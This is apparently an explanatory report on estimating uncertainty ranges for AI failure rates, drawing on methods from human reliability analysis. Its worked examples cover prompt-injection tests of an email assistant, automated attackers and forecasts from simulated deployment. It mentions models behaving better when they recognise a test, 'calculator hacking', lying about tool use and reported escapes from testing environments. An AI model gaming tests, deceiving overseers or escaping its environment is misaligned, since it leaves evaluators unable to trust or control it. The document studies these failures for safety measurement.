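The same sensitivity appears in tasks unrelated to ethics. Lee and Kang (2026), in *LatentMD*, asked nine models for documents containing blocks of computer code, which Markdown, a simple formatting language, marks off with lines of repeated characters. A model that puts the whole document inside such a block can accidentally close the outer block when it ends an inner one. Between 40% and 55% of documents had this error when the prompt didn't mention an outer block. When the prompt required one, many combinations of model and task failed on all 180 prompts,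 which gives a Wilson interval of 97.9% to 100%. Lee and Kang describe that condition as a stress test, not an estimate for ordinary use. The interval is narrow because they chose a condition in which nearly every document fails.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked small models which of ten positions in a text had an artificial disturbance in the model's internal activations, with "none" as another possible answer. They then changed only the answer labels. In runs without a disturbance, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "none" 96.7% of the time when the positions were labeled with letters in alphabetical order, and 13.3% of the time when they were labeled with digits in shuffled order.

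The table gives the failure rates with their 95% Wilson intervals, calculated as if all trials were independent.

| Study | What changed | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, Claude Sonnet 5 | One speaker or several | 10% (8% to 13%) | 97% (95% to 98%) |
| Ren and colleagues, 15 models | Reason given for the edit | 14% (9% to 21%) | 66% (58% to 73%) |
| Ren and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra | Reason given for the edit | 0% (0% to 28%) | 100% (72% to 100%) |
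| Zou and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Answer labels and their order | 3% (1% to 17%) | 87% (70% to 95%) |

The two intervals in each pair don't overlap. These are extreme cases, because researchers report sensitivity to wording when they find it, and many changes of wording probably have very little effect. But they show that an interval measured with one wording can't be assumed to hold for others.

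The effects of wording differ too much between models for an analyst to apply a multiplier, as HRA would for a performance shaping factor. In the pay-stub test, Llama made eight edits out of ten when the user mentioned the loan and four when the user blamed a printing error, the reverse of the general pattern.

### Graders, tools and versions

The person or AI model that grades the runs will make mistakes. If the grader catches a share s of the real failures and wrongly flags a share f of the good runs, then

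measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

true rate p = (measured rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

When failures are rare, false alarms matter most because there are so many good runs to flag. If the grader in the email test catches 90% of real failures, the measured rate of .024 implies a true rate of .027 if the grader raises no false alarms, .016 if it flags 1% of good runs, and .0045 if it flags 2%. If testers checked 100 good runs by hand and found two false alarms, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the false alarm rate would be .002 to .07, so all 12 measured failures could still be the grader's mistakes.

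In this case it would be easy to read the 12 flagged runs, but missed failures are harder to find. If a person reads 100 of the 488 unflagged runs and finds no failures, then by the rule of three, up to about 3% of the unflagged runs could still be failures. Those 14 additional failures would raise the rate from .024 to .052.

Grader accuracy can also vary between models. Lee's team first used an automated classifier, which agreed with human labels between about 70% and 95% of the time depending on the model. Differences in grading error can therefore look like differences between models. So the team had two people recode every answer, and the two coders agreed on 98% of answers before settling the rest. That is good agreement for failure rates near 10% or 97%, but for a rate near 2.4%, disagreement over 2% of runs would be nearly as large as the rate itself.

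NAAIMES advises testers to check AI graders against human judgements on a representative sample and to consider using several graders. Published standard errors may still omit the uncertainty that comes from the grader. In *Scoring What Matters*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) compare successive versions of a model using an AI judge whose scores can vary from one call to the next. They store and reuse the first score for each answer, and state that their standard errors exclude the variation between repeated calls. This is reasonable for comparing versions under the same judge with few judge calls, but it makes the standard errors too small for a range around an absolute failure rate.

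The software around a model is another source of variation. NAAIMES notes that providers can serve the same model with different context lengths or less precise arithmetic, which can materially change its abilities. Answers can vary even at temperature zero, when a model always picks its most probable next word, because of how providers batch requests. Simulated tools can also affect behaviour. In the pay-stub test, the editing tool reported success without changing the file, so a model that reread the file would see the old amount. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that this could influence what the model did next.

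A failure rate also applies to only one version of a model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations over several releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more for 11 of the 20. Rates also drifted while a single version was in use, often by more than they changed between versions. OpenAI had updated the model's instructions during those periods, which may account for some of the drift.

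Small tests will usually miss changes of this size. Kaur calculates that if one model fails 1% of the time and another 0.5%, a test with 520 prompts per model has only a 23% chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

### From the test to use

A sampling interval applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur points out that a test with no failures sets no upper bound on the failure rate in use unless the tester assumes some connection between the test and use. For example, if the 100 test messages are all in English and the assistant obeys hidden instructions only in other languages, its failure rate on the test will be zero no matter how many English messages the testers add.

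Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries to see how closely tests resemble ordinary use. On a measure of textual similarity, prompts in the test sets scored .18 to .19 with one another and under .06 with the real queries. But the comparison covers only ordinary conversations, and the test prompts may resemble what real attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

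The overall failure rate depends on the mix of users because it is an average weighted by traffic. Suppose the assistant fails on .1% of ordinary messages and 30% of messages written by skilled attackers. If attackers send 1% of the messages, the overall rate is .4%. If word spreads that the attack works and their share rises to 5%, the rate becomes 1.6%, although the model has not changed. Attackers can also learn from each failure and improve, which would raise the 30%.

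Williams and colleagues tried to reduce the gap between test and use by simulating a release. They took conversations from an earlier model's users, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader counted misbehaviour in these replies and, after the release, in real conversations. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of the observed rates. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for a behaviour they call calculator hacking, in which the model exploits a shortcut. They had predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and observed 35.2.

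Errors by a factor of 2 to 5 are about what the Handbook's EFs of 3 and 5 allow, but the largest errors would fall outside an EF of 10. These errors don't include any error by the grader, because the same grader produced both the forecast and the observed rate.

The researchers also separated errors caused by the simulation from errors caused by changes in what users asked. They did this by having GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own users as well as from GPT-5.2's. On its own users' prompts, any difference between the simulated and real replies had to come from the simulation, for instance from tools that behaved differently. Such differences caused most of the largest errors, and without them the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The change in what users asked therefore mattered less than the researchers expected, but both groups were ChatGPT users only one release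 apart. The data also excluded business customers, outside developers, the Codex coding product and conversations with attached files, so the result may not carry over to a new product.

Simulation was not clearly more accurate than the simplest forecast, that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better on 8 of the 11 categories of misbehaviour whose rates changed substantially. For an established product, the last observed rate may therefore be a reasonable central value.

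Very rare failures need other methods, since *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that simulated deployment loses resolution for them. A query that a model refuses nearly every time still has some small probability of drawing a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this probability for each test query and take the ten highest. After the transformation −ln(−ln p), these values fall roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare such queries are. Extending the line forecasts the highest probability among many more queries.

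Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, made from only 900, came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time for misuse. If the errors were lognormal and unbiased, their EF would be about 13. Another method, called log-normal, fits a bell curve to the transformed values of all the test queries. It differs from the lognormal of HRA because it treats −ln p, rather than p, as lognormal. This method underestimated the risk from the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line fit. In forecasts of how common dangerous queries would be, the bell curve was wrong by three to four orders of magnitude on average, and the straight line by less than one. A curve that fits most of the data can evidently be badly wrong in the tail, where HRA also has the least data to support its lognormals.

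The forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same source, so they account for the scale of use but not for a change in users. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method for a single query. The researchers sample answers from a deliberately unsafe model, then weight each answer by how much more or less likely the real model is to produce it than the unsafe model is. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only about a 5% chance of including even one such answer. Neither method removes the dependence on the choice of prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, the estimated probabilities of extreme resource use varied substantially across 12 models and the sets of prompts the researchers sampled from.

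A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose it fails 2% of the time when it takes a situation to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 40% of test prompts, the measured rate is 1.2%. If it recognises 95%, the measured rate is 0.1%, a twentieth of the rate in use. More trials would make the tester more confident in the measured rate but would not correct the error.

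How much this happens in practice is disputed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence. In one study of open-weight models, remarks by a model that it was being tested had little effect on its answers. In another, such remarks made the Kimi K2.5 model refuse more often, and in a third, reasoning about being tested made models act covertly less often. The review also cites a finding that models trained on documents about how tests work scored better on safety tests without ever mentioning a test. NAAIMES therefore cautions that a model may notice a test without saying so.

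*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) examines which cues reveal a test to a model. It takes summaries of real tasks that staff had given to an AI coding assistant and runs them inside the test software. If the model still suspects a test, the cue is probably in the software and not the task. Some cues may be unavoidable, because many dangerous situations are ones where nobody yet uses these models. Williams and colleagues found that simulated deployment produced signs of test recognition about as often as real conversations did, and much less often than traditional tests.

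Models may also have seen a test's questions in training. NIST has started a programme that withholds its test data from models until they are tested, initially for models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

### Failures nobody tested for

Every rate discussed so far is for a failure that someone had already thought of and written a marking rule for. Other failures are left out of the calculation, as extraneous acts are in HRA, and this creates completeness uncertainty. PYMNTS mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped from their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The email test could not have predicted such an event at any sample size, because its grader checks only for replies that follow a hidden instruction.

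Testers can limit this uncertainty to some extent by searching for anything unusual. Before estimating rates, Williams and colleagues run an automated audit of the simulated conversations to look for new kinds of misbehaviour. They report that the audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. They ran that test after the fact, so they already knew there was something to find.

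The advance prediction for GPT-5.4 was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in ChatGPT at a rate of about .003% or more. By the rule of three, a bound that low needs about 100,000 conversations without a case. It also assumes that the audit would detect every case, and if it detects only half, the bound doubles to .006%. Even at .003%, a new kind of failure would occur 3,000 times in every hundred million replies. The bound covers only ChatGPT conversations, and a model that can browse websites or run software has many more ways to fail.

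## Building an uncertainty range for an AI failure rate

Testers can put an error factor (EF) around an AI failure rate, as analysts do for an HEP. They can calculate the part of the range's width that comes from sampling, but they have to assume the rest unless someone has compared earlier test results with what later happened in use.

### What an error factor is worth in failures

Suppose a test finds k failures in n trials. With the Jeffreys prior, the failure rate has a beta distribution with

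α = k + ½ and β = n − k + ½

For rare failures, the width of this distribution relative to its median depends almost entirely on k, the number of failures. Two failures in 1,000 trials and two in 100,000 give rates a hundred times apart but almost the same EF. The table lists each percentile as the expected number of failures in another test of the same size, and calculates the EF as the square root of the ratio of the 95th percentile to the 5th.

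| Failures found | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | EF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.23 | 1.9 | 31 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 2.2 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 10 | 16 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 85 | 100 | 118 | 1.2 |

An EF of 3, the Handbook's factor for most routine work, therefore corresponds to about two observed failures, and an EF of 10 corresponds to less than one. These counts are slightly lower than the Clopper-Pearson ones because that method widens its intervals to guarantee coverage.

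No lognormal distribution fits the uncertainty in a failure rate well when a test finds no failures. After 2,000 trials without a failure, the median rate is .00011, the 95th percentile is .00096, and the 5th percentile is about .000001. The 95th percentile is 8 times the median, but the 5th is less than a hundredth of it. A lognormal with the same 5th and 95th percentiles has a median only a quarter as high, and one with the same median and 95th percentile has a 5th percentile 14 times too high.

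The lower bound also depends more on the prior than on the test. A flat prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, raises the lower bound 26-fold but the upper bound only from .00096 to .0015. A tester who sees no failures should therefore report the upper bound or the beta distribution itself. HRA already has a distribution of this shape. SPAR-H's beta for a mean HEP of .01 is almost exactly what 48 trials without a failure would give.

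### Four failures in 2,000 trials

Suppose testers of the email assistant write 2,000 messages with hidden instructions, all set in the inbox of one accounting firm, and run the assistant once on each. It obeys the instructions in four of them. The median estimate of the failure rate is .0021, with a 90% range of .0008 to .0042.

The assistant will also work in other inboxes, with messages from real senders. Assume that the rate in other settings could differ from the accounting firm's by an EF of 3, and that the rate in use could differ from the rate in a test by an EF of 5. These two widths are illustrative. They are typical sizes for HRA, and nobody has measured them for this assistant. If the three sources are independent and multiply, their σ² values add up:

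| Source | EF | σ² | Share of total σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling (4 failures in 2,000) | 2.3 | 0.24 | 15% |
| Choice of setting (illustrative) | 3 | 0.45 | 27% |
| Step from test to use (illustrative) | 5 | 0.96 | 58% |
| All three | 8.3 | 1.65 | 100% |

The range becomes .00025 to .017, and the mean rises to .0048, more than twice the observed rate of .002. The chance that the true rate is above .01 is 11% with all three sources of uncertainty, compared with less than one in 10,000 with sampling uncertainty alone.

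If the testers run 200,000 trials, a hundred times as many, and find 400 failures, the sampling EF falls to 1.1 but the total falls only to 7.0, and further trials would not lower it. If they keep the original 2,000 trials and reduce the test-to-use EF from 5 to 2.5, the total falls to 5.2. The testers therefore gain much more by checking their test against real use than by running more trials.

The record of expert estimates suggests that people who choose such widths by judgement usually make them too narrow, so the 3 and the 5 need supporting evidence.

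### Measuring the spread between settings

Testers can replace the 3 by repeating the test in several settings and separating real differences between the settings from chance. Suppose they run 2,000 messages in each of six kinds of inbox and find 4, 8, 10, 12, 20 and 30 failures.

The logarithms of these counts have a variance of 0.50. Chance alone gives each logarithm a variance of roughly one divided by the count, which averages 0.11 here. Subtracting this leaves a variance of 0.39 for real differences between settings, which gives a σ of 0.63 and an EF of 2.8.

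That EF applies to one new inbox picked at random. If the assistant will serve many kinds of inbox, the testers need the typical rate across them. The variance of that rate's logarithm is about 0.50 ÷ 6, which gives an EF of 1.6. The same distinction applies to human error probabilities for one crew on one night and for all crews over many years.

Six settings are too few to measure the spread well. The estimated EF is 2.8, but with these counts the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.8 to 11. A failure rate of zero has no logarithm, so testers with many zero-failure settings need a beta-binomial or mixed model. The calculation also assumes the six settings are a fair sample of the inboxes the assistant will handle, which is unlikely if the testers chose the ones that were easiest to write.

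### Comparing forecasts with rates in use

To measure the test-to-use error, a developer must write down a forecast, release the model, and then count the same failures in the same way. Williams and colleagues published forecast and observed rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, so we can calculate how wide the uncertainty range around their forecasts needed to be. For each behaviour, we take the natural logarithm of the observed rate divided by the forecast. The root mean square of these 20 values is 0.87, which gives an EF of exp(1.645 × 0.87) = 4.2.

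Besides the forecast of no change from the previous model, they published a second forecast for nine kinds of disallowed content. It used a test made of difficult prompts, on which earlier models had misbehaved. For each kind, they fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the test rate and the real rate for three earlier models, then used the line to convert GPT-5.4's test result into a forecast of its real rate. The table gives the same calculation for each method.

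| Forecast | Behaviours | Within a factor of 3 | Largest miss | EF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated deployment | 20 | 17 | 21-fold | 4.2 |
| Previous model's rate | 20 | 16 | 5-fold | 3.5 |
| Simulated deployment, disallowed content only | 9 | 8 | 3.5-fold | 2.4 |
| Difficult prompts, converted | 9 | 7 | about 46-fold | about 15 |

One behaviour, calculator hacking, accounts for much of the first EF, which would be 2.5 without it. The difficult prompts gave poor forecasts in two categories, extremism and non-violent wrongdoing. GPT-5.4 had produced no unsafe answers in either category in the test, so the conversion forecast almost no failures in use. In the other seven categories, its forecasts were all within a factor of about 2.

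Based on these figures, an EF of 5 seems reasonable for some tests and too small for others. The email assistant's hand-written messages are more like the difficult prompts than like a replay of real traffic. An EF of 15 around .0021 gives a range of .00014 to .03, though that EF is based on only nine categories, and two of them account for most of its size.

A measured EF of this kind should replace several rows of the worked example rather than be added to them, because the gap between forecast and observed rates already includes differences between settings and some sampling error. If each simulated forecast came from about 200,000 replies, the size of OpenAI's sample of GPT-5.2 conversations, sampling error would account for roughly a tenth of the squared error.

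Outside evaluators usually can't replay private conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares predictions based on recent private conversations with predictions based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were off by an average factor of 1.75 with the private data and 2.44 with WildChat. If the errors were lognormal and unbiased, those averages would correspond to EFs of about 2.7 and 4.4.

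Before releasing a new model, a developer can measure how much of the forecast error comes from the simulation itself by comparing simulated and real rates for the model already in use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that these rates differed by a median factor of 1.2 for GPT-5.5. According to the card, OpenAI could not fairly check its pre-release forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed its simulation method too much. When a developer improves its forecasting method, its past forecasts may therefore no longer show how large the method's error is.

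Agents that use tools are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services that change. For internal coding work, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. A judge model then compared a real session with a simulated one. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had no extra help, and 49.5% of the time when the imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. Guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence that the simulated sessions look real, but their failure rate could still differ from the real one if the simulation misses the rare situations that cause failures.

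### Scoring past ranges

Once a developer has published several ranges, the simplest check is to count how many contained the rate later observed. We can try this with Williams and colleagues' figures, using separate data to set the width and to test it. The forecast errors for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in nine categories of disallowed content imply an EF of 3.0. Ranges that wide around the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 would have contained 17 of the observed rates, while well-calibrated 90% ranges should contain about 18.

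That is a respectable score, but 20 ranges are too few to detect moderate overconfidence. If a developer's 90% ranges actually contained the true rate only 80% of the time, there would still be a 63% chance that 16 or more out of 20 would contain it. The 20 behaviours also share one simulation and one set of grading methods, so a single fault could affect many of them. A near miss and a 21-fold miss also count the same, so a developer should publish the size of each miss as well.

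Williams and colleagues' own scoring rule measures how probable the observed count would be if the point forecast were exactly right, so it ignores ranges. It also gives most weight to common failures. In the comparison with the previous model's rates, fabricating facts and lying about tools moved the total score by large and nearly equal amounts in opposite directions, while a fivefold change in extremist content barely affected it.

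An uncertainty range that is reliable under one set of conditions may not be reliable under another. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tests conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible answers meant to contain the right one a stated share of the time. Across eight models, coverage (how often the set contained the right answer) stayed close to the 90% target when the method was calibrated and used under the same settings. When the settings differed, coverage in the worst case fell below target for almost every model, and for six of the eight even on the most stable of four datasets. More cautious methods restored coverage in nearly all cases but gave larger sets of answers. Similarly, ranges that have been reliable for a model as a chatbot are weak support for ranges around its behaviour as an agent.

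### When a lognormal is the wrong form

Multiplying a high failure rate by an EF can give an upper bound above 100%. The 15 models that Ren and colleagues tested tried to edit the pay stub in 66.2% of trials when the user mentioned a printing error, and three times that is 199%. Testers can apply the EF to the odds instead, as SPAR-H does with its multipliers. A rate of 66.2% means odds of about 1.96 to 1. Dividing and multiplying those odds by 3 gives .65 to 1 and 5.9 to 1, or rates of 40% and 85%. For rates as low as .002, odds and probabilities are almost equal, so the two methods give nearly the same range.

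Some prompts always cause a failure and others never do. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini Argon each made edits in none of ten trials with one wording and in all ten with each of the other two. No bell curve, on any scale, fits rates of 0, 1 and 1. The tester can instead count each wording as one observation, and two out of three gives a 95% Wilson interval of 21% to 94%. Claude Fable, Claude Opus and Muse Spark each made no edits in 30 trials. The upper end of their interval is 11% if the tester counts trials and 56% if the tester counts wordings.

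The difference also matters to users. If four of the 2,000 test messages always fool the email assistant, the average failure rate is .002, but a person who receives one of those four every morning will see a failure every day, and someone who receives only the others will never see one.

Attackers search for prompts that work, so their success depends on the prompts that make the model fail most often, not on its average failure rate. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an automated attacker's hidden instructions failed 99.79% of the time, a success rate of .0021. If attempts were independent and each had that chance of success, an attacker would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

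A persistent attacker can reuse any prompt that worked. Suppose the chance of success varies between prompts as a lognormal with a median of .0021 and an EF of 10. The best of 1,000 prompts would typically work about 18% of the time. That figure depends on the far end of the tail, where a lognormal fit is least reliable. Jones and colleagues got better forecasts in the tail from a straight-line fit, but left estimating its uncertainty to future work. A better way to report an attack test is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, plotted against the number of attempts. OpenAI does this for attackers that adapt over a conversation. The curve still applies only to attackers about as skilled as the ones in the test.

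Even forecasts of ordinary failures may have tails too heavy for a lognormal. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 times for its simulated forecasts, which corresponds to an EF of 2.7 if the errors are lognormal and unbiased. Under that distribution, fewer than one forecast in 100,000 should miss by 15-fold or more, but the 21-fold miss occurred in a set of 20 forecasts.

If forecasts are usually too low, they need to be shifted upward, because widening the range equally in both directions adds low values that there is no reason to expect. For GPT-5.4, five of the 20 forecasts were too low by more than a factor of 2, and none was too high by more than a factor of about 1.5. Observed rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had already averaged about 1.4 times the forecasts. If each GPT-5.4 forecast had been multiplied by 1.4 and given an EF of 2.7, the spread of the earlier errors after the same correction,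 the ranges would have contained 19 of the 20 observed rates. The uncorrected forecasts, with a wider EF of 3.0, gave ranges that contained 17.

Testers often know the direction of a bias but not its size. Difficult prompts make the measured failure rate higher than the rate in ordinary use, while a model's ability to recognise tests may make it lower. When asked, GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of the sessions in each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, the upper bound of the range should move more than the lower bound.

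### Many copies of one model

All copies of a deployed model share the same unknown failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a model's measured failure probability by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. Models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in expected failures. The paper also applied several definitions of failure to the same 90 prompts, with 9,000 answers per model, and the ratios between models changed with the definition.

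The uncertainty also scales with the number of queries. If the email assistant handles a million messages with hidden instructions, the worked range gives a median of 2,100 failures, a mean of 4,800, and a 90% range of 250 to 17,000. If 1,000 unrelated assistants instead handled 1,000 messages each, and the errors in their estimated rates were independent, the mean would be the same but the range would shrink to about 4,300 to 5,300.

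Using a second copy to check the first has the same weakness. With an EF of 8.3, the mean probability that both fail is about five times what an analyst gets by treating their failure rates as separate unknowns. It is higher still if the same message can fool both copies.

### Ranges in current risk models and safety reports

The most detailed ranges in recent AI risk work come from experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks built for the nonprofit SaferAI. Each multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does. The researchers first estimated these quantities for attackers who use little or no AI, then asked how they would change if AI systems reached given scores on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

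For one of the nine models, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates with confidence intervals, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. The researchers fitted a distribution to each expert's answers, ran a separate Monte Carlo simulation for each and pooled the results. This method preserves disagreement that a consensus procedure like ATHEANA's can hide.

The experts' intervals reflected very different levels of confidence. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers varied much more than their estimates of probabilities, which can't exceed 1, and the disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues also had language models play the experts. The models' estimates of probabilities were close to the human ones, but the models usually gave lower estimates for quantities and expressed less uncertainty, especially about more capable AI.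 The comparison doesn't show that the narrower ranges were more accurate, because nobody yet knows the true values.

Developers' reports contain less of this information. The GPT-5.6 card forecasts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break OpenAI's harassment policy. An accompanying chart gives a 90% range for how much simulated and real rates would differ through chance alone. That range covers measurement noise but not changes in users from one model to the next. Applying the error factor of 4.2 from the GPT-5.4 forecasts would give a range of about 2 to 36 per 100,000, though the newer simulation may be more accurate. The GPT-6 Astra card gives 95% confidence intervals for refusal rates on a fixed set of attacks, and warns that results from its difficult tests do not estimate how often failures occur in typical use.

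Anthropic has described catastrophic risks in words rather than numbers. Its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 rated the risk of the model's own misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe as very low, but "not completely negligible". In August 2026, the company raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). These labels don't show how much the estimate rose. If "very low" meant .0001 to .001 and "low" meant .001 to .01, the estimate could have risen by anywhere from a few per cent to a hundredfold.

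Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice must report risk estimates for their most advanced models to the EU's AI Office. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that the estimates may take any of these formats, whether quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code that covers these models.

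The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for uncertainty, including the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". To meet that requirement with numbers, a company would need a record of forecasts and outcomes. If the limit for the email assistant were a failure rate of .005, the worked example's median of .0021 would pass, its mean of .0048 would barely pass, and its 95th percentile of .017 would fail.

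### Whether to give a number at all

Murray and colleagues argue for full distributions because specific numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, which they can't do with a purely qualitative assessment. In the worked range, for example, a critic who thinks that 8.3 is too narrow can say whether the 3 or the 5 is wrong and propose a measurement to settle it. A distribution also gives the mean that a PRA needs and lets an analyst combine several uncertain steps.

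The usual objection is that a precise distribution makes guesses look like data. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that a Monte Carlo result is only as good as its input distributions, and that experts may overrate a risk because of one recent, widely reported failure. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They cite nuclear power as an industry that moved from describing risk in words to estimating it in numbers, but reviewers found the error bounds in its first full study far too narrow. Still, the reviewers could identify what was wrong with the bounds because the study's calculations were published.

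When testers have seen no failures, an upper bound is easier to defend than a full range. OpenAI cautions that simulated deployment can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues, for example, set an upper bound of about .003% for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds, and that their audit of about 700,000 conversations would notice any that appeared at least ten times. A kind that occurred at a rate of .00286% would be expected to appear 20 times, and would have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With up to ten such kinds, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%.

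The rule of three would give a ceiling nearly seven times lower for the same 700,000 conversations, because it assumes the audit would notice even a single case. Reporting the higher ceiling is more honest, and its assumptions are explicit enough for critics to challenge.

Upper bounds have drawbacks for other uses. They depend on the size of the test, so a model with 500 clean trials gets a higher bound than an equally safe one with 5,000. Multiplying them exaggerates the risk of a sequence. If three independent steps each have a median of .01 and an EF of 10, their upper bounds multiply to .001, but the 95th percentile of the product of the three probabilities is .000054. A bound also gives no mean, so a regulator can't use it to estimate expected harm.

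Anthropic's ratings come closest to the position that some risks should have no number. The strongest reason for that position is that there is no count of failures for a catastrophe caused by an AI system's own actions, and the argument about its likelihood depends on questions such as whether the model could hide its abilities. Swain and Guttmann similarly gave no estimate for some human errors, writing that they had no basis for one.

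Verbal risk ratings can still be wrong or badly supported. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported another "very low" rating, for the risk of the model automating research and development.

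By the rule of three, eight weeks of public use without an incident are consistent with a rate of up to about 20 incidents a year, so they provide almost no direct evidence about a catastrophe that might happen once in a century. They are better evidence about whether the model has dramatic abilities that testers missed, since many users would have had a chance to find them. Someone who gives a verbal rating can combine the two kinds of evidence without saying how much weight each one carries, but would have to decide on the weights to give even a crude range.
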